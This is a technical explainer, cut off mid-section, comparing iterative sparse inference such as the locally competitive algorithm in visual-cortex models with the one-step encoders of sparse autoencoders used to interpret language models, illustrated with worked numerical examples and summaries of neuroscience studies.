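# Iterative sparse inference in the visual cortex and one-layer encoders in sparse autoencoders

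## Sparse codes and the two ways of computing them

Sparse coding represents each input, such as a small patch of an image, as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set. In the 1990s, neuroscientists proposed it as a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Since 2023, researchers have used a close relative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the internal activity of language models into parts that a person can understand.

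Both fields model the data with the same equation and use nearly the same measure of a good sparse code, but they differ in how they find it. Sparse coding models of cortex compute the code from scratch for each input, over many small steps. A standard sparse autoencoder computes it in one step, using a function trained in advance. Researchers disagree about how much this shortcut distorts the results and how much of the trouble with sparse autoencoders has other causes.

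### The model and the objective

The shared equation is x = Φz + ε. The input x is a list of M numbers. For an image patch, these are the pixel brightnesses, and for a language model, they are the activations (output values) of one layer at one point in a text. The dictionary Φ is a matrix with K columns, called atoms, each of which is a pattern of M numbers. The sparse code z contains one strength for each atom, most of which are zero. The noise ε is whatever the atoms don't account for. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) explicitly included this term in their model of images, which let them specify how precisely a code should reproduce its input.

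Atoms have length 1 by convention. The overlap of two atoms is their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 0 for perpendicular atoms and 1 for identical ones. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the input has dimensions (K > M). At most M directions can be mutually perpendicular in M dimensions, so some atoms of an overcomplete dictionary must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the classical lower limit on the largest overlap, ignoring sign, as √((K − M) / (M(K − 1))). For three atoms in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5.

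Overcompleteness has a second effect. There are more unknown strengths than there are numbers in the input, so many different codes rebuild the same x equally well. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimizing

½‖x − Φz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is half the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction Φz. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily this sum is penalized. A higher λ generally gives fewer active atoms and a worse reconstruction. The sum is a workable substitute for the number of active atoms, which measures sparsity more directly. Minimizing that number exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large dictionaries in general.

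The convention about length matters because without it, one could double every atom and halve every strength. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code any sparser.

### Sparse inference and dictionary learning

The objective has two unknowns, the codes and the dictionary. Sparse inference finds the code of a single input given a fixed dictionary, while dictionary learning finds the dictionary from many inputs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes the usual procedure as alternating between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary with the codes fixed.

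The two tasks depend closely on each other. To adjust the dictionary, gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the error. Each step adds to atom i a small multiple of zᵢ(x − Φz), averaged over inputs. The atom therefore changes only in response to inputs whose code includes it, and it moves toward whatever the reconstruction missed. When inference assigns an input to the wrong atom, the step changes the wrong atom. Inference depends on the dictionary in turn, because it can select only atoms that the dictionary contains.

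Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) make both points about sparse autoencoders in particular in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. In practice, a misleading feature at the end of training is hard to diagnose because it could have started as an error in either task.

### Where the two traditions come from

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether sparsity could explain why simple cells in V1 respond to structure at a particular place, orientation and scale. They cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and started with a dictionary of 192 random atoms. For each patch, they minimized the objective over the code until the objective changed by less than 1%. They updated the atoms after every 100 patches, and the dictionary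 settled after about 4,000 updates, or some 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the resulting atoms were localized, oriented patterns, each tuned to a particular scale. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, instead produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly looked like no known cortical cell. The learned atoms matched biology well but not exactly. Their average bandwidth (the range of spatial scales they cover) was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2. Three sparsity penalties, including the sum of absolute values, gave qualitatively similar results. These findings are evidence about the dictionary and leave open how real neurons arrive at their codes.

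That first dictionary had fewer atoms than the patches had pixels, although the method allowed for more. Olshausen and Field (1997) then studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the input, so a unit's response is no longer a purely linear function of the image. They suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had observed in simple cells.

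Interpretability researchers came to the same mathematics from a different problem. Many neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

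One proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more features in a network's activations than the activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. Such a network has to use overlapping directions, which can work if few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated the effect in very small networks but called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. The definition they adopt therefore requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that can read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

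If activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions, finding those directions is dictionary learning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made this connection in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, citing the 1997 paper. They also credited earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who had applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models of the Pythia family. Their features scored higher than individual neurons and several other decompositions on an automated measure of how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last.

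Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms from 8 billion activation vectors of a 512-neuron layer. For the largest dictionary, the lower limit on the greatest overlap between two atoms is only about 0.04. A single overlap of that size does little harm, but each atom can overlap with more than 131,000 others.

### Iterative and amortized inference

Iterative inference starts with an initial code for each input and updates it repeatedly using the dictionary. Each update compares the reconstruction with the input and corrects the code, until the code barely changes. During this process, the atoms in effect compete to account for the input.

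Amortized inference replaces the cycle with an encoder, a function trained once and then applied to every input. The term comes from accounting and refers here to spreading the computation used in training over all later uses. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a threshold. Each entry of the result is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent, and the decoder multiplies these activations by the dictionary to rebuild the input.

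A one-layer encoder is faster than an iterative method but less accurate. With 131,072 latents and 512 inputs, the encoder needs about 67 million multiplications for each activation vector. A plain iterative method needs up to twice that for every step, because it first rebuilds the input and then compares the remaining error with every atom. Ten steps therefore take up to twenty times as many multiplications as one pass through the encoder, a considerable difference over 8 billion vectors.

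Vafaii and colleagues trained an iterative model with up to 524,288 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. When they evaluated it, they used ten inference steps per input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that solving for a code input by input "does not scale to modern language models", which is too strong as a general statement. However, Vafaii and colleagues list the amount of computation required as a limitation, and much larger language models remain a harder case.

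Accuracy here means how close a code comes to minimizing the objective. An iterative method minimizes the objective separately for each input. With the dictionary fixed, the objective is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and a well-designed method can get as close to the optimum as needed by taking enough steps. An encoder has to use one fixed function for all inputs. O'Neill and colleagues use the term "amortization gap" for the shortfall between the best code such an encoder can give and the optimal one. Even an optimal code can misdescribe the data if the dictionary is wrong or the penalty favors the wrong explanation.

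### What the code stands for

Unlike the code in a sparse autoencoder, the code in the cortical model is the activity of neurons. The image supplies x, and each entry of z is a prediction of how strongly some cell in V1 responds. Physiologists can test these predictions by recording from cells.

In interpretability, x is a vector of neuron activations. The code is an analyst's interpretation of that vector, computed afterward by a separate tool, and nothing in the network need hold the number zᵢ. There is also no list of true features to compare the code with. Cunningham and colleagues based their method on the assumption that "ground truth network features" exist and that a good dictionary will approximate them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although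 they counted the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of something real.

A better sparse code therefore means different things in the two fields. Whether V1 neurons compute such a code is a question about the brain that experiments can address. For a language model, a lower value of the objective means that the analyst's description of the activations has a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Showing that the network uses that description requires separate evidence.

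### A three-atom example

A small dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions lets us compare the methods by hand. The atoms are φ1 = (1, 0), φ2 = (0, 1) and φ3 = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The overlap is 0 between φ1 and φ2, 0.6 between φ1 and φ3, and 0.8 between φ2 and φ3. The input is φ3 with no noise, so x = (0.6, 0.8) and the true code is (0, 0, 1).

The simplest way to look for features is to take the inner product of the input with each atom, which gives a raw match. Vafaii and colleagues write out what a raw match contains in the noiseless case. It is the atom's own strength plus the strength of every other atom multiplied by its overlap:

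φᵢᵀx = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢᵀφⱼ) zⱼ

| Atom | True strength | Contribution from overlap | Raw match |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 = (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| φ2 = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| φ3 = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

All three features look present, though only one is. Using the raw matches as a code also gives the wrong reconstruction, because 0.6φ1 + 0.8φ2 + 1.0φ3 equals (1.2, 1.6), which is twice x.

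A good reconstruction would not show that a code is the true one either. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) reconstructs x perfectly, even though it leaves out the only atom actually present in x. Only the penalty distinguishes it from the true code, because its strengths add up to 1.4 and the true code's add up to 1.

Some overlaps are easier to deal with. Shi and colleagues describe three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, where every overlap is −0.5. If one feature is active with a positive strength, the other two raw matches are negative, and setting negative values to zero recovers the code exactly. In the present example the misleading matches are positive, so the same rule removes nothing. The size of a single match also doesn't show whether its feature is present. The input (0, 0.8), which contains φ2 at strength 0.8, gives φ2 the same raw match of 0.8. Only the matches of the other atoms differ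 between the two inputs. They are 0.6 and 1.0 when φ2 is absent, and 0 and 0.64 when it is present.

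## Explaining away by lateral inhibition

In the three-atom example, we could tell whether φ2 was present only from the matches of the other atoms. This kind of dependence is the basis of explaining away in probability theory, in which support for one cause falls when another accounts for the same evidence.

The textbook illustration is a wet lawn. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each have a probability of 0.2, independently of each other, and that either one wets the grass. Both occur with probability 0.04, only rain with 0.16, only the sprinkler with 0.16, and neither with 0.64, so the grass is wet with probability 0.36. Because the sprinkler always wets the grass, the probability that it ran, given wet grass, is 0.20/0.36, or about 0.56.

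Now suppose we also learn that it rained. Rain has a probability of 0.20, and rain together with the sprinkler has a probability of 0.04, so the sprinkler's probability is now 0.04/0.20 = 0.20, the same as before we saw the wet grass. Rain is enough to explain the wet grass, so the grass is no longer evidence for the sprinkler. If we had learned instead that it had not rained, the sprinkler's probability would have risen to 1.

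Evidence of rain can also be indirect. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet roof, which is evidence of rain but not direct evidence about the sprinkler. It still makes the sprinkler less likely, because rain now explains more of the wetness on the grass.

In sparse coding, the atoms are the possible causes and the input is the evidence. The more two atoms overlap, the more they compete to explain the same part of the input.

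### Inhibition from the gradient of the objective

Lateral inhibition follows directly from the objective. Hold the dictionary fixed and consider codes whose strengths are all positive. Increasing the strengths changes the squared-error term at a rate of −Φᵀ(x − Φz) and the penalty at a rate of λ. Gradient descent moves the code in the opposite direction:

dz/dt ∝ Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦz − λ

For a single atom i, which has an overlap of 1 with itself, this becomes

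dzᵢ/dt ∝ φᵢᵀx − zᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢᵀφⱼ) zⱼ − λ

This is the inference rule of Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, which has the slope of whichever penalty they chose in place of λ.

The first term is the raw match. The sum has the same form as the contribution from overlap that contaminates a raw match, but it uses the current estimates of the strengths instead of the true ones. If the estimates are right, subtracting the sum removes the contamination exactly. In the example, once z₃ reaches 1, the match of φ1 falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the match of φ2 falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because the third atom accounts for all the evidence for the other two. The term −ΦᵀΦz therefore implements explaining away.

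A network can compute this term through connections between units in the same layer. Each active unit j sends unit i a signal of strength −φᵢᵀφⱼ zⱼ. Units with perpendicular atoms have no connection. If φᵢᵀφⱼ is negative, the signal is positive and the units excite each other.

Unlike the sprinkler, which keeps a probability of 0.20 after we learn about the rain, φ2 will end up with a strength of exactly 0. The rule searches for the single code with the lowest objective, which is the most probable code when the noise is Gaussian and the prior makes large strengths exponentially rare. That code does not indicate whether another explanation was almost as good.

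### The locally competitive algorithm

Plain gradient descent is poor at producing exact zeros. The slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a strength that should vanish tends to hop back and forth across zero. Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen solved this problem in 2008 with the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which gives each unit both an internal state u and an output a. The outputs are the network's current estimate of the sparse code:

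τ du/dt = Φᵀx − u − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a, with a = T(u)

In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) compare the internal state to a neuron's membrane potential. The constant τ sets how quickly the internal state changes.

The drive, Φᵀx, is the vector of raw matches and stays constant as long as the input does. The leak, −u, pulls the state toward zero, so a unit that receives no inhibition settles at its drive. In the inhibition term, subtracting the identity matrix I removes each atom's overlap with itself, so a unit is inhibited only by other units, in proportion to their output and their atoms' overlap with its own.

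The threshold function T turns the state u into the output. For non-negative codes, Paiton and colleagues use a soft threshold that gives an output of 0 when u is at most λ and u − λ above that. Units below the threshold do not inhibit others. The original version also allows negative outputs.

We can check that such a network solves the original problem by looking at where it comes to rest. Setting du/dt to zero gives u = Φᵀx − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a. For an active unit, u − a = λ, and rearranging gives

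φᵢᵀ(x − Φa) = λ

At equilibrium, the residual x − Φz has an inner product of exactly λ with each active unit's atom. Slightly increasing that unit's output would therefore reduce the reconstruction error by as much as it raised the sparsity penalty. For a silent unit, the inner product is at most λ, so turning the unit on would not reduce the error by more than it raised the penalty. These are the conditions for a minimum of ½‖x − Φz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over non-negative codes, and because the objective is convex, any code that meets them is a global minimum. The network moves steadily toward such a code because each active unit's output changes in the direction that lowers the objective.

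### Iterative shrinkage-thresholding and the worked example

On a digital computer, the usual counterpart of the LCA is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Each step corrects the code using the remaining reconstruction error and then applies a soft threshold:

z ← T(z + ηΦᵀ(x − Φz)), with threshold ηλ

Here η is the step size. In *WARP-LCA*, Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) note that the LCA with soft thresholds matches ISTA when it runs in discrete steps. If the LCA advances by one full time constant per step, its new state is Φᵀx − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a, which equals a + Φᵀ(x − Φa). Applying the threshold gives ISTA with η = 1. With shorter time steps, the state keeps part of its previous value, so the LCA follows a different path from ISTA but has the same resting points.

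ISTA is guaranteed to converge if η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. The objective then never rises between steps, and its distance from the minimum is at most a constant divided by the number of steps. Perpendicular atoms have L = 1, and overlap between atoms raises L. In the three-atom example, L is 2, so the step size can be up to 0.5.

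Larger steps can make the units overshoot. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the first three codes are (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), (0, 0, 0.04) and (0.476, 0.668, 0.9). All three units respond to the same unexplained input at once, then inhibit one another, and the cycle repeats.

With η = 0.5, the steps are smoother. The first step halves the raw matches to (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), then subtracts the threshold ηλ = 0.05 from each, which gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.45). The table shows how the code changes from there.

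| Step | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.128 | 0.204 | 0.640 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.840 | 0.097 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.095 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.095 |

The first step achieves 96% of the total reduction in the objective, but it leaves all three features on when only one is in the input. φ1 stays on until step 42 and φ2 until step 46.

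The later steps are slow because they hardly change the reconstruction. Only the small difference in penalty between (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) drives them, shifting z₃ by about 0.01 per step. A code can therefore have a nearly optimal objective and still use the wrong features, so when a method stops early or approximates the result, a low loss alone does not show that the competition has finished.

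The LCA settles at the same code, (0, 0, 0.9). The third unit receives no inhibition, so its state equals its drive of 1.0 and its output is 0.9. The first unit's state is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06, and the second's is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. Both states are below the threshold of 0.1, so the outputs are 0.

The output of 0.9 is below the true strength of 1. The penalty causes this shrinkage, because a slightly smaller strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Once the active atoms are known, it is easy to correct this by fitting their strengths again without the penalty, which here restores the value of 1.

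A wrong choice of atoms is harder to correct. If the input had come from φ1 at strength 0.6 and φ2 at strength 0.8, x would be the same, and the LCA would again settle on φ3 alone, explaining away both true causes.

### Soft and hard thresholds

A hard threshold avoids the shrinkage by outputting 0 when u is at most λ and u itself when u is above λ. In effect, the objective now includes a fixed penalty of λ²/2 for each active unit, regardless of how strongly it is active. A unit acting alone with a match of b can reduce the squared-error term by b²/2, so turning it on lowers the objective when b is greater than λ.

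This penalty makes the objective non-convex, so a network can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Kasenbacher and colleagues name this as one of two main drawbacks of the LCA with hard thresholds. The other is that the LCA is slow, typically needing hundreds of iterations.

Both problems appear in the small example. With a hard threshold of 0.1, the true code (0, 0, 1) is a resting point, but so is (0.6, 0.8, 0), because the first two units together inhibit the third by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which cancels its drive. A network that starts from zero reaches neither. All three units cross the threshold before much inhibition has built up. While they stay active, the charge does not depend on their strengths, and the strengths stop changing as soon as they rebuild the input, at about (0.30, 0.40, 0.50). This code has a charge of 0.015, three times that of the true one. With a soft threshold, the constant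 pressure on every active unit would have kept pushing the code toward φ3.

Kasenbacher and colleagues propose giving the LCA a better starting point. Their method, WARP-LCA, uses a convolutional network to predict the internal states that the LCA would reach after many iterations, and the LCA then refines the prediction. They found that predicting these states worked better than predicting the sparse outputs directly. They trained the dictionary and the predictor on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and ran both the LCA and WARP-LCA for up to 1,000 iterations. They report that starting from the prediction led to better minima and sped up convergence by orders of magnitude.

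Their main comparison is with an LCA that starts from zero, so it shows more about how much the starting point matters than about how the method ranks against other sparse solvers. It also shows that iterative and amortized inference can be combined. A trained function supplies a first guess, and recurrent inhibition corrects it for each input.

### Other forms of competition

Several other mechanisms also make the response of one unit depend on its neighbors. Three of them are easy to confuse with the LCA.

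Winner-take-all keeps a fixed number of the most strongly driven units and silences the rest, regardless of how much their atoms overlap. Divisive normalization divides each unit's drive by a measure of the whole group's activity. The table applies simple versions of both to two inputs, φ3 alone and a mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5. The mixture gives raw matches of 1.3, 0.4 and 1.1. The simple version of normalization divides each match by the sum of all three, while models of cortex usually add a constant to the sum and often square the drives.

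| Method | Code for φ3 | Code for φ1 + 0.5φ3 |
|---|---|---|
| True code | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| One winner | (0, 0, 1) | (1.3, 0, 0) |
| Two winners | (0, 0.8, 1) | (1.3, 0, 1.1) |
| Divisive normalization | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | (0.46, 0.14, 0.39) |
| LCA, λ = 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0.94, 0, 0.44) |

No fixed number of winners gives the right features for both inputs. Keeping one winner misses φ3 in the mixture, and keeping two adds φ2 when only φ3 is present. Even when the two winners are the right pair, their strengths are too high, because each match still includes a contribution from the other atom. In the LCA, the number of active units depends on the input, and inhibition removes most of the other atom's contribution.

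Divisive normalization divides every match by the same number, so all the units stay on and the ratios between their matches do not change. This helps keep responses within a limited range when image contrast varies, but it does not select which atoms account for the input. Versions in which each unit has its own weighting of its neighbors can be more selective.

Predictive coding is much closer to the LCA. In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, higher units send a prediction Φz back to the level below, where separate error units compute x − Φz. The higher units then adjust their activity according to Φᵀ(x − Φz), which expands to Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦz, the same drive and explaining away as in the LCA. Predictive coding subtracts the prediction from the input through feedback, whereas the LCA subtracts the overlap between coding units through lateral connections. Predictive coding also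 does not require a sparse code. With the same penalty and threshold, the two circuits would settle on the same code, so recording only that final code could not distinguish them.

### How competition changes a unit's response

Competition also changes which inputs a unit responds to. Paiton and colleagues distinguish pointwise nonlinearities, which depend on only one unit, from population nonlinearities, which depend on the whole layer. A threshold applied to a raw match is pointwise, while the LCA and divisive normalization are population nonlinearities.

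In the earlier example, the third unit's output is 0.9 when the input is φ3. Adding 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to φ3, moves the input to (1.0, 0.5). The raw match of φ3 remains 1.0, so any pointwise function of it also stays the same. But the new input also matches φ1 well, so in the LCA the first unit turns on and inhibits the third, whose output falls to 0.56. A change of the same size in the opposite direction turns on the second unit instead. Because φ2 overlaps with φ3 more than φ1 does, the third unit's output falls further, to 0.28.

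Paiton and colleagues describe this effect using iso-response surfaces, the sets of inputs that produce the same response in a unit. For a single layer with pointwise nonlinearities, these surfaces are flat and perpendicular to the unit's weights. In the LCA they bend away from the origin, because an input that departs from the unit's preferred direction must be stronger to produce the same response.

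They measured the bending in networks trained on 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural images. The networks had 512, 1,024 or 2,560 units, which is 2, 4 or 10 times the number of pixels in a patch. In each network, they examined 600 two-dimensional slices of image space for each of 100 units. Half of the slices passed through the weights of another unit, and half ran in random directions. Each slice contained 900 test images, for a total of 54 million image presentations per network.

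The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices defined by other units' weights. They bent more in more overcomplete networks, although going from 2 to 4 times overcomplete made little difference compared with going from 4 to 10 times. The smallest network also had a lower sparsity penalty (0.55 instead of 0.8), so comparing it with the others does not isolate the effect of size. The two larger networks had the same penalty, so the difference between them is better evidence of that effect.

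Curved surfaces should make units more selective. Paiton and colleagues first tested this with gratings, the striped patterns that physiologists use to measure a neuron's orientation preference. They compared an LCA network with a linear autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder with a pointwise sigmoid function, each with 768 units. They tested each unit with gratings of its preferred stripe width, at 16 orientations and 8 stripe positions. The LCA units had the narrowest tuning across the different preferred stripe widths.

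The three networks had learned different weights, which could account for some of the difference. Tuning to gratings is also ambiguous, as Paiton and colleagues point out, because a linear unit with a sufficiently elongated filter can be narrowly tuned. They therefore ran a second test, comparing the LCA with a linear network that had the same weights. For each unit, they collected the natural image patches that produced at least half of its maximum response. The LCA units had fewer such patches, and those patches were closer in direction to the unit's weights.

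The networks had the same weights, so the dictionary can't explain the difference in their responses, but the LCA had both a threshold and inhibition, while the linear network had neither. A soft threshold alone makes a unit more selective by this measure. With λ = 0.1, a drive of 0.5 is half the maximum drive of 1.0, but it produces an output of 0.4, which is less than half the maximum output of 0.9. Some of the reduction in the number of patches could therefore come from the threshold. The bending of the response surfaces is stronger evidence for an effect of inhibition, because no pointwise threshold in a single layer can produce it. A feedforward network with several layers can also produce curved surfaces and could in theory imitate the LCA, but Paiton and colleagues note that ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

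### Resistance to adversarial changes

Paiton and colleagues used the same geometry to predict the effect of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input intended to make a network misclassify it. The most efficient way to raise a unit's response is to move perpendicular to its iso-response surface. For a pointwise unit, this means adding a copy of its weights to the existing image. For an LCA unit, the surface is curved, so the path first leads toward the direction of the weights and then follows it. The altered image should therefore look more like the pattern the unit represents.

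They tested this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. One group of classifiers had an LCA as its first layer, and the control group had an ordinary first layer with a pointwise nonlinearity. Both groups had the same number of trainable weights, and the researchers calibrated the classifiers so that a given confidence corresponded to about the same accuracy in each. For each of 10,000 test images from each dataset, they picked a wrong label at random and changed the image in small steps until the classifier assigned that label 90% confidence.

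In all but one comparison, the attack had to change the image more on average when the classifier had an LCA layer. On MNIST, the altered digits often resembled the target. For example, a 1 came to look like a 3. A second type of attack on one pair of MNIST classifiers gave similar results. The LCA layer helped less on the photographs and with deeper classifiers, and it was unclear whether the changes to the photographs were related to the target category. Moderately increasing the number of units did not improve robustness, although it had increased the curvature slightly.

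Paiton and colleagues write that the method does not significantly affect accuracy. Their figures support this for MNIST, where the LCA versions were slightly better in all four comparisons, with accuracies of 98.45% to 98.76% against 98.04% to 98.40%. On the photographs, the LCA versions were worse in all four comparisons, by 1 to 5 percentage points (56% against 61% at most).

A difference in training also makes the cause of the added robustness less certain. The LCA layer learned its dictionary from images without labels, while the first layer of the control learned from the labels together with the rest of the classifier, so the two groups differed in their features as well as in how they computed their responses. A control with the same dictionary and no inhibition, like the one in the natural image test, would have separated these effects.

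## Does the visual cortex perform iterative sparse inference?

We can't infer from the LCA's useful properties that the brain contains one. Researchers who describe V1 as a sparse coder may mean that its neurons fire sparsely, that its filters resemble a learned dictionary, or that its circuits make neurons compete to explain each image. A one-layer encoder can also have sparse outputs and realistic filters, so only competition distinguishes the cortical model from a standard sparse autoencoder.

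### Sparse firing and learned filters

The best-known evidence for sparse firing comes from awake macaques. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from V1 neurons while the animals viewed natural scenes or stimuli that simulated natural viewing. When the stimuli extended beyond a cell's classical receptive field, the region in which a stimulus on its own changes the cell's firing, individual cells became more selective, activity across the population became sparser, and pairs of neurons responded less alike.

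Sparse firing alone is weak evidence for competition, because any unit with a high enough threshold is silent most of the time. The effect of stimuli around a cell's receptive field is more informative, because a threshold on the cell's response to its own receptive field can't produce it. Lateral inhibition can, and so can divisive normalization if the cells that set the divisor cover a wider area.

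Sparseness also has two meanings. The sparse coding objective limits how many units respond to one image (population sparseness), but many experiments measure how few images make one cell respond (lifetime sparseness). If ten cells all respond to the same single image out of ten, each cell has high lifetime sparseness, but that image activates all ten. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* cites imaging work by Tang and colleagues in two monkeys, whose V1 cells had average lifetime sparseness of 0.49 and 0.41. We cannot tell from those averages how many cells responded to each image.

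Whether activity in V1 becomes more or less sparse during development doesn't show whether V1 uses sparse coding. Berkes and colleagues found that activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animals mature, which seemed to contradict the theory because sparse coding models were known for becoming sparser as they learn. However, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that some of these models also become less sparse.

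Evidence about V1's filters is evidence about the dictionary. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) compared three sparse coding models with data from animals raised under six kinds of abnormal visual input. All three models reproduced the observed changes in receptive fields about equally well. This supports the idea that visual experience shapes V1 as dictionary learning predicts, but because the models agree, the result does not show how V1 computes its responses.

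The shapes of normal receptive fields are a harder test. Ringach (2002) measured receptive fields in macaque V1 and found many compact, blob-like ones that classical sparse coding rarely produces. Rehn and Sommer (2007) obtained a more realistic variety by limiting the number of active units instead of penalizing the sum of their strengths. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) also cites work in which a more brain-like network improved the match. The original mismatch is therefore evidence against a particular penalty and implementation more than against competition. A good match is also only modest evidence for competition when researchers can choose the penalty that produces it.

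### Surround effects in an LCA

Zhu and Rozell trained a four-times overcomplete dictionary on natural images, ran an LCA with it, and tested the responses of 72 model units by repeating classic physiology experiments. They used the same settings for all the main experiments and did not tune the network to any one effect.

One of these effects is end-stopping. Some V1 cells respond more strongly as a bar of light gets longer, then more weakly once it extends past the receptive field. Some model units did the same. Zhu and Rozell showed why by separating the inputs to one unit. The drive from the image levels off when the bar outgrows the unit's atom, but inhibition keeps growing. Most of the inhibition comes from units further along the same line, which represent the long bar better.

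The model also reproduced weaker responses to large gratings, stronger suppression when the surrounding stripes match the cell's preferred orientation, and suppression by a second grating laid across the first. Large gratings suppressed most model units only a little and a minority strongly, as in recordings from cats. However, the effects often differed in size from those in real cells.

| Measure | Cortex | LCA model |
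|---|---|---|
| Best grating size at low contrast, relative to high | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Median facilitation by the surround, high contrast | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Median facilitation by the surround, low contrast | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response left after adding a crossed grating, low contrast | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Response left after adding a crossed grating, high contrast | 0.71 | 0.95 |

All the effects in the table are weaker in the model than in real neurons. Zhu and Rozell suggest that part of the difference arises because real neurons saturate at high contrast, which their model leaves out. They could also match some conflicting physiological reports by changing the model's settings, but this flexibility makes each match less persuasive. They attribute the conflicts to differences in species or anesthesia.

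More recently, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reported that particular natural features suppress macaque V1 neurons even when they seem unrelated to the features that excite them. An LCA can behave this way, because a pattern that leaves a unit's raw match unchanged can still activate competing units that inhibit it. Other networks with inhibition could do this too, so physiologists needed a way to directly measure one neuron's influence on another.

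### Stimulating a single neuron

If the cortex runs an LCA, active neurons in such an experiment should lose activity in proportion to their overlap with the stimulated one. For the earlier mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5, the network settles at (0.94, 0, 0.44). If we force the third unit's output up by 0.1, the first unit's output falls by 0.06, because their atoms overlap by 0.6. The second unit stays silent, so its output doesn't show the change in its inhibition.

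Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, made a measurement of this kind in awake mice. They put a light-sensitive protein in a sparse set of excitatory neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. They could then make one chosen neuron fire with a laser, a method called optogenetics. Test recordings indicated that each stimulation added about six spikes over a quarter of a second. While the mice watched faint gratings, the researchers tracked the activity of the surrounding neurons with a fluorescent calcium indicator. As a control, they also aimed the laser at sites without a light-sensitive cell.

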